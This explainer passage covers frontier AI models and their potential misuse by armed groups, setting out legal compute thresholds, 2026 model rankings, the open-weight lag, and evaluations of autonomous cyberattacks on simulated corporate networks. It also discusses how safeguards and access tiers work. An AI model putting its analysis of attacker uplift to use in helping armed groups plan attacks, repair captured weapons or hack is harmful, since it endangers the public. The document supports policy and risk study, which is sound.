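# Frontier AI models and their misuse by armed groups

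## What counts as a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. Examples include the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. People use them to write software, analyse documents and work through problems in science and engineering. Some of these abilities would also be useful to people planning violence. Since 2023, developers and governments have treated the use of these models by insurgents, terrorist organisations or individual attackers as a risk that needs its own rules. Those rules apply only to some models, so it matters how a law defines which ones are covered.

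### Basic terms

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, whereas a program that reads licence plates does one. The model's abilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer feeds the model a very large body of text, images and computer code, split into small units called tokens, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts that material well. The developer then trains the model on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and has it attempt tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all these stages. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and legislators have set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros).

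Users reach a closed model only through a service, so its provider can monitor what they ask, refuse them or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, and cannot then withdraw them. Either kind of model can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

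Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Harm that a model causes through its own errors or aims is a separate problem with different remedies, although the same law often deals with both. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, compared with what that person could do without it. A chemist who asks a model for facts in her own textbooks gains almost nothing, but a novice whose mistakes the model corrects over several weeks may gain a lot, even if every fact was in a library.

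An armed group is an organised non-state group that uses force, such as an insurgency or a terrorist organisation. Armed forces belong to states. They buy or build AI under their own governments' authority, and limits on what the public may do with a model restrain them very little. A lone attacker plans or commits violence without belonging to a group. An armed group may have money, members with technical training and years to fail and try again, while a lone attacker usually has to supply every skill personally. The same model could therefore help them by quite different amounts, and a safeguard that stops an impatient individual may not stop an organisation that can assign people to getting around it.

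### How the term entered the law

"Frontier" became a term of AI policy in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, applied the word to highly capable foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses) that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as large-scale models that go beyond what the most advanced existing models can do. This definition left out danger and, read literally, excluded every model already on the market. For its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, the British government used a more workable definition: general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

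Two days before the summit opened, President Biden had signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which avoided the word "frontier" and regulated "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the order's two definitions of the term. The first, based on what a model could do, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. One example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do this met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

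Companies could not settle such a test by calculation, yet they had to know whether the order's reporting rules applied to them. The order therefore included the second definition as a placeholder, to be used until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in use.

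California's SB 1047 also used a compute threshold. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". The second criterion was meant to cover later models that reached the same ability with less compute. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly removed that criterion and required a model to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the Senate's version guarded against missing capable models that needed little compute, while the Assembly's guarded against including cheap models that needed a lot. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his stated reasons was that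 smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, that kept the 10^26 threshold. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. Illinois had also enacted a law on frontier models by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

### What the definitions say

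| Measure | Compute line | Test of ability | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Serious risk to security or public health | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, as a presumption | Matches the most advanced models | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | None | Signed into law |
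| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | None | Cyber ability, on a classified benchmark | In force; voluntary |

The European Union's AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission may accept or reject that argument. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the category based on its parameters, training data, benchmark results or number of users, so in the terms of *Legal Considerations for Defining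 "Frontier Model"*, passing the threshold is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. The Commission may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the legal database AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Developers cannot rebut the classification of a foundation model above this threshold, and officials cannot designate one below it as a frontier model. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a model built only to design proteins is outside the law however much compute was used to train it. Executive Order 14110 had set a much lower compute threshold for biological data with such models in mind.

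SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, fall only on large developers. Revenue is an odd measure for this purpose, since a young company can raise billions from investors and train a very strong model before it has many sales. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which companies such laws should cover remains one of the main design choices for California.

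Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act with amendments that brought the Legislature's text close to California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds the two laws identical in scope, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, apart from two qualifiers. The New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. The first qualifier probably excludes few important models, since a company that offers a model across the United States will have users in New York.

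President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 drops compute as a criterion. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists it as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises it in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and the defence of classified networks, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other national security officials. Developers may ask whether a model under development is likely to qualify, and may give the government access to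 a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or clearance.

Two features of that test matter for armed groups. It measures the ability to attack and defend computer systems, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at laboratory troubleshooting could fall outside the definition. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold is. One argument for secrecy is that publishing the benchmark would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and give developers something to tune their models around. But secrecy also prevents a company from working out in advance whether its model meets the definition, which it can do with a compute threshold.

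That advantage is a large part of why legislators chose compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can stop serving its purpose, particularly when it sits in a statute that is slow to amend. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which generally favours the method, recommends that regulators update the thresholds as technology and markets change and use other metrics alongside them.

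### A worked example

A common estimate for the compute of a pretraining run is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Both inputs are invented and describe no actual product. The estimate gives:

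6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold used by the American states. EU law therefore presumes it to be among the most capable models in the world, but California and New York do not classify it as a frontier model. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train it on about 83 trillion tokens. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would bring the total to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the states' threshold.

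The result also depends on the model's design. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. A second hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would need only 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 20 trillion tokens. That is below both thresholds, even though the model has five times as many parameters as the first.

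### Do later stages of training count?

The formula covers only pretraining, but developers now do much of their work afterwards. Some old Claude models show how much that work can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures that Anthropic released for its 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The three had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result. The test configurations differed, so small gaps deserve little weight, but a law that counted only pretraining would still miss a good part of what makes a model capable.

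The American statutes also count computation used after the original training run. SB 53 includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, and Gluck reports that New York's count is cumulative in the same way. The European Act uses the phrase "cumulative amount of computation", and its recitals extend this to work that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Our hypothetical developer could therefore cross the American threshold without changing its pretraining run, but it would have to use another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP on later stages, more than three times what the pretraining took.

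Under SB 53, a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for a harmful purpose will fall far short of that. Fine-tuning the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, for example, would take about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1/20,000 of the compute used in the original training run. These laws were written for companies, and an armed group that altered a model would instead be subject to ordinary criminal law.

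### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, one could assume that any frontier model had used more than 10^26 operations in training. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that laboratories use such measures to set common limits on the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

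That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that backslashN (2026) relayed on the discussion forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. The comparison with the statutes' 10^26 line is therefore close, though perhaps not exact. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run onward, so the total for a third release built on an old base model includes the compute for that base and every later modification. A company that counted only the new work on each release would get a lower total.

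If Anthropic's count matches the statute's, most of the year's Claude releases, including some that were among the best models in the world when they appeared, are not "frontier models" under California or New York law. A company releasing such a model would not have to publish the transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model.

Anthropic may still be covered by these laws. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a company needs only one model above the line to count as a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so one such model would make it a large frontier developer. Replying to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov read the statement as consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable lines, which is a reasonable guess from an outsider. The disclosure also doesn't exclude any model from the European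 category, because a figure below 10^26 can easily be above 10^25, and the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of the compute used. The federal order of June 2026 does not use compute as a criterion. The figures are for Claude, so they don't show how much compute OpenAI, Google or the Chinese developers used.

The disclosure showed that the compute threshold the states use already misses some of the most capable models on the market. Critics had mostly complained that compute thresholds would cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, projected that any fixed threshold would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or rise over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In October 2026, seven weeks before the disclosure,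 the technology investor David Sacks made the same complaint about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, lower than the states' threshold, and Sacks expected it eventually to cover much of Silicon Valley, including start-ups (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). He may well be right. No single threshold seems able to avoid both problems, because the amount of compute that separates a leading model from an ordinary one depends on how good the developer's methods are, which varies between companies and from year to year.

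California has begun to look beyond a numerical threshold. In November 2026, the governor's office published recommendations that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### A moving frontier and a fixed harm

Even with better measurement, the frontier would still be defined relative to other models, while the ability a person needs to do a particular harm is not. A model leaves the frontier when enough others overtake it, even if it has not changed. The chemistry of the nerve agent sarin is the same as it was in 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released it in the Tokyo subway, and a model that can guide a novice past the hard steps of making some weapon will still be able to do so when it is three generations old.

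Hacking fits this picture less well, because defenders repair their software, which can raise the level of skill an attacker needs. For chemical and biological weapons, the required skill changes much more slowly, if at all.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a sixth every twelve months. If a dangerous task is just within reach of a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP, then at that rate a developer could reach the same level with 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months and with 10^24 after about 31 months. The last figure is below every general compute threshold in the table. The estimate is for general ability as benchmarks measure it, and a particular skill could spread faster or slower.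 Cheaper chips would let developers who are limited by money reach that level sooner.

Raising a threshold to keep up with the frontier widens the gap between the models it covers and the models capable enough to be dangerous. Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The relative threshold covers a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which suits a regulator with a small staff. But as the largest training runs grow, it drops older and smaller models, including any that are already good enough to help with an attack. A group choosing a model for a harmful task doesn't need the best one, only one that is good enough and preferably unmonitored.

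Two of the earlier definitions used a fixed level of capability. Executive Order 14110 covered models that would substantially help non-experts with weapons, regardless of what else was on the market, and the second part of the definition in the Senate version of SB 1047 was based on the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Neither is law today. California's legislators recognized in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. But the statute requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes so that "frontier model" continues to apply to models at the frontier. A recommendation to raise the threshold would fit that instruction,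 even though the models no longer covered would be as capable as before.

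## Which models are at the frontier in December 2026?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both closed models, lead most rankings at the start of December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 models are close to them on many tests, and the strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by some months. The table is based on tested ability, whether or not a model meets any legal definition of "frontier".

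| Model | Developer | Released | Type | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed | Paying subscribers; developers |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Closed | Vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Closed | Paying subscribers, universities; developers |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Closed | As for Astra, at a quarter of the price |
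| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October 2026 | Closed | Paying subscribers; developers and companies |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Weights on 27 July 2026 | Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | By 3 December 2026 | Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By 16 October 2026 | Open-weight | Anyone with the hardware |

Any list of frontier models goes out of date within weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Argon as Google's latest frontier model when the company opened it to the public in October. By 26 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis was testing a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called an impressive improvement but overrated.

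Meta and xAI are further back. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its Intelligence Index, but had not scored the stronger "Full" version. Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of 74 models on that index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, said on 10 November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model that is cheaper than Fable.

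Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 drew the most attention in 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most users will rent the hardware or go through a hosting company. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) put it within three points of Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June, at about a fifth of the cost. In the same month as K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4 was due to leave preview.

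### How the models are ranked

A single benchmark is a poor guide to which model is best because it can't separate the leading models once they all score near 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks, and is based on the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper, but Epoch holds full rights to the index.

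The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A statistical fit estimates all three jointly from models' actual scores, so nobody decides by hand which tests are hard. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its predicted score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

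The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

In November 2026 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as Fable 5.2 a week later. The formula predicts that models at 169 and 174 would score about 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a difference too small to see, and about 87% and 91% on WeirdML. Epoch therefore needs to keep adding harder benchmarks to tell the leading models apart.

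A gap of five points is also not much larger than the uncertainty on some scores. For example, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138. Scores change after publication too, because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model as results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee first analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### What the score leaves out

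Lee's breakdown shows that a single score can hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Other rankings order the leading models differently. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including biology and cybersecurity, but found it weak at software engineering.

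The index is most likely to underrate specialised models. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable within its domain, so the index could miss a biological design tool that would help someone make a weapon. A separate index for hacking draws on many benchmarks that the general one omits.

High scores also don't guarantee competent work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is somewhat reassuring for attacks that would require long, messy work without supervision, but less so for those where a person can check the model's output and ask again.

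The index also doesn't measure what a model will refuse to do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. That difference could matter more to someone planning an attack than several points on the index.

### Converting a gap into time

Points mean little to most readers, so analysts often convert them into months. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. The conversion is then:

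lag in years = gap in points ÷ 14

A model that is 7 points behind the leader trails by 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5 years, or about six months.

The result is reliable only if progress is steady. By the same rule, the five-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 equals a little over four months of progress, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only about two months after GPT-6 Astra appeared. Progress has recently been faster than the trend, averaging about 17 points a year from o1-mini (137, September 2024) to Fable 5.2 (174, November 2026).

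### How far behind are the open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be nearly seven months, not four. The leading closed models were probably improving faster than the long-run trend during those months, so each point corresponded to less time. The four-month figure is better to quote because it doesn't depend on an assumed rate.

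Public benchmarks probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers tune open-weight models for benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* tested this with 17 benchmarks, 8 of which keep their questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. An armed group's problems are not on any public benchmark, so the longer lag seems the better guide to what the group would get from an open-weight model.

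Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking fall in between. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

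*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, which are for individual models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag can therefore shrink abruptly when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grow until the next one.

### Three tiers within one company

"The frontier" can also differ within a single company, depending on a person's access. The public can pay for one set of models, vetted users can get more, and staff have models that nobody outside the company can use.

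Fable 5.2 is in the public tier. It costs developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Subscribers do not always get the model they chose. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards send many requests about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, by default Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

Mythos 5.2 is in the second tier, which is open to organisations that apply and pass a check of their identity and work. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers when it launched the model in September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

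The restricted tier is sometimes an early stage of the public one. Google first gave Argon to a small group of testers working on cyber defence (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to subscribers about two weeks later. Anthropic, by contrast, releases Mythos alongside Fable and keeps Mythos restricted.

Kaplan's 4 December post on pacing the frontier gave more detail on the third tier by including three unreleased Claude models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the same scale. So Anthropic had a higher-scoring model by September, two months before it released Fable 5.2. The November model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, which is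 more than the gain from Fable 5 to 5.1 or from 5.1 to 5.2.

The score of 186 is not directly comparable to Epoch's 174, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of Epoch's work. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, but no index score for it is public.

Developers eventually release some internal models but not others. The evaluation group METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's launch. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after it failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

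An outsider could use an internal model only by stealing it or by recruiting or deceiving someone with access. In practice, an armed group is therefore limited to the public tier and models it can download, unless it can pass as a vetted user.

### Older and cheaper models

Even that overstates what a group needs, because abilities that were new and expensive one season are often available in a cheaper model the next. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, outperforms August's Fable 5.1 and costs 40% less, according to Techzine's *Claude Fable 5*. In the company's own comparison table, Opus 5.5 does better on nearly every test. With its safeguards switched off, it also beat Mythos 5.1, the previous model for vetted users, on both cybersecurity tests and on protein design. Public access to those skills then depended on the safeguards of Opus 5.5.

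GPT-6.2 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. On one evaluation it outscores GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, at about a seventh of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Rojas reports that Sol and the larger GPT-6.2 Astra both reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry.

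Providers can retire old closed models but not Kimi K3, whose weights are public. Several old closed models are still in service, including the two Opus models that take over Fable's flagged requests. If the average gap of 8 points still held in November, the best open-weight model would score about 166 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o1, the best model of any kind at the end of 2024, scored 143. Even a lag of ten months, the longest of the estimates above, would put today's best open-weight models ahead of every closed model on sale in December 2025.

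## Which of their capabilities would help an armed group?

An armed group needs money, recruits, information, working equipment and people who know how to use it. Frontier models can help with each of these to some extent. Testers have closely measured the models' abilities in hacking and biology, but have published much less on how well they help with planning an ordinary attack or maintaining vehicles.

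Developers typically test whether a model can help with CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), run sophisticated cyberattacks or carry out AI research on its own, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of industry practice. The quickest method is to compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A "bottleneck" assessment tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, testers compare how novices with and without the model perform on a harmless version of a long sequence of attack steps. Simulations take the longest, but they show what people can do with the model's help as well as what the model can write.

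### Turning scattered information into a plan

Someone planning anything complicated can usually find the facts, but they are scattered across manuals, forums, maps and videos, often in a language the person can't read, and few of them fit the person's circumstances. A frontier model can search this material, translate it, arrange it into steps and answer questions about unclear steps. Most leading models also accept speech and photographs, which helps users who read poorly or don't know what a part is called.

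The best measurements of this ability come from tests on scientific tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could take seconds to write laboratory instructions suited to the reader's level of knowledge, which would take an expert several hours. Working as agents, models also found genetic sequences in online databases when the testers had named neither the sequences nor where to look. They were worse at assembling what they had found, and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order.

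The benefit to an armed group would be fewer botched attacks. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure in terrorism. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by its count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. The comparison is loose because, by the article's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, and a chatbot's advice is a poor substitute for that. But the article is right that people are more likely to use information that is easy to get, even if a determined searcher could have found it anyway.

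A group's structure affects how much it gains. Terrorism researchers Broekaret and Clarke point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and also inspire attackers who act in their name, so technology that makes planning easier is especially useful to them. For example, a cell that cannot bring in an instructor can ask a model instead. Broekaret and Clarke also warn against "narratives of pandemonium". One practical reason for caution is that novices often can't tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones, because they read much alike.

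### Operating and repairing equipment

The Breaking Defense article also describes a hypothetical case in which militants in Africa capture a Russian heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. A model finds a Russian manual and an English video, then translates both into Bambara, a language spoken mainly in Mali. The scenario is plausible. Models tend to be less reliable in languages with little written material online, such as Bambara, but many people in Mali could ask in French instead.

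A model can help with repairs in a similar way. The user describes a fault in a vehicle, generator, radio or drone, perhaps with a photograph, and the model suggests a likely cause and something to check. The user reports the result and the model revises its suggestion. This could meet a constant need, since an armed group often uses old or captured equipment and has no manufacturer to call.

Models' ability to help with troubleshooting has been tested much less in workshops than in laboratories. The AI Security Institute found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. That result may not carry over to a garage, even though the exchange is much the same. The model has only the information the user gives it, and a mechanic relies on sounds, smells and the feel of a loose part, which are harder to pass on than a scientist's written record.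 *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, also found that models from mid-2025 often gave novices incorrect instructions, although accuracy has risen since. A group with one moderately good mechanic would probably gain more than a group with none, because the mechanic would notice when a suggestion made no sense.

### Cyber operations

An armed group can use hacking to steal or extort money, gather information about its enemies, and occasionally disrupt a service from a distance. Hacking has usually required specialists, and few groups have them.

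The simplest tests of this ability are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a small target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

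Each challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can require dozens of steps in the right order. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The model starts with access to the network and must explore it, move across several machines and network segments, and gain control of the whole system without human help. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Testers let the model use up to 100 million tokens and count the steps it completes, so a failed attempt still shows how far the model got.

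In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all 10, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts at the institute's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

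An attacker can get more from the same model by paying for longer runs. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind both simulations, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the gains did not level off within the range tested.

However, "The Last Ones" was an easy target because it had no defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through it. The institute then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National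 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

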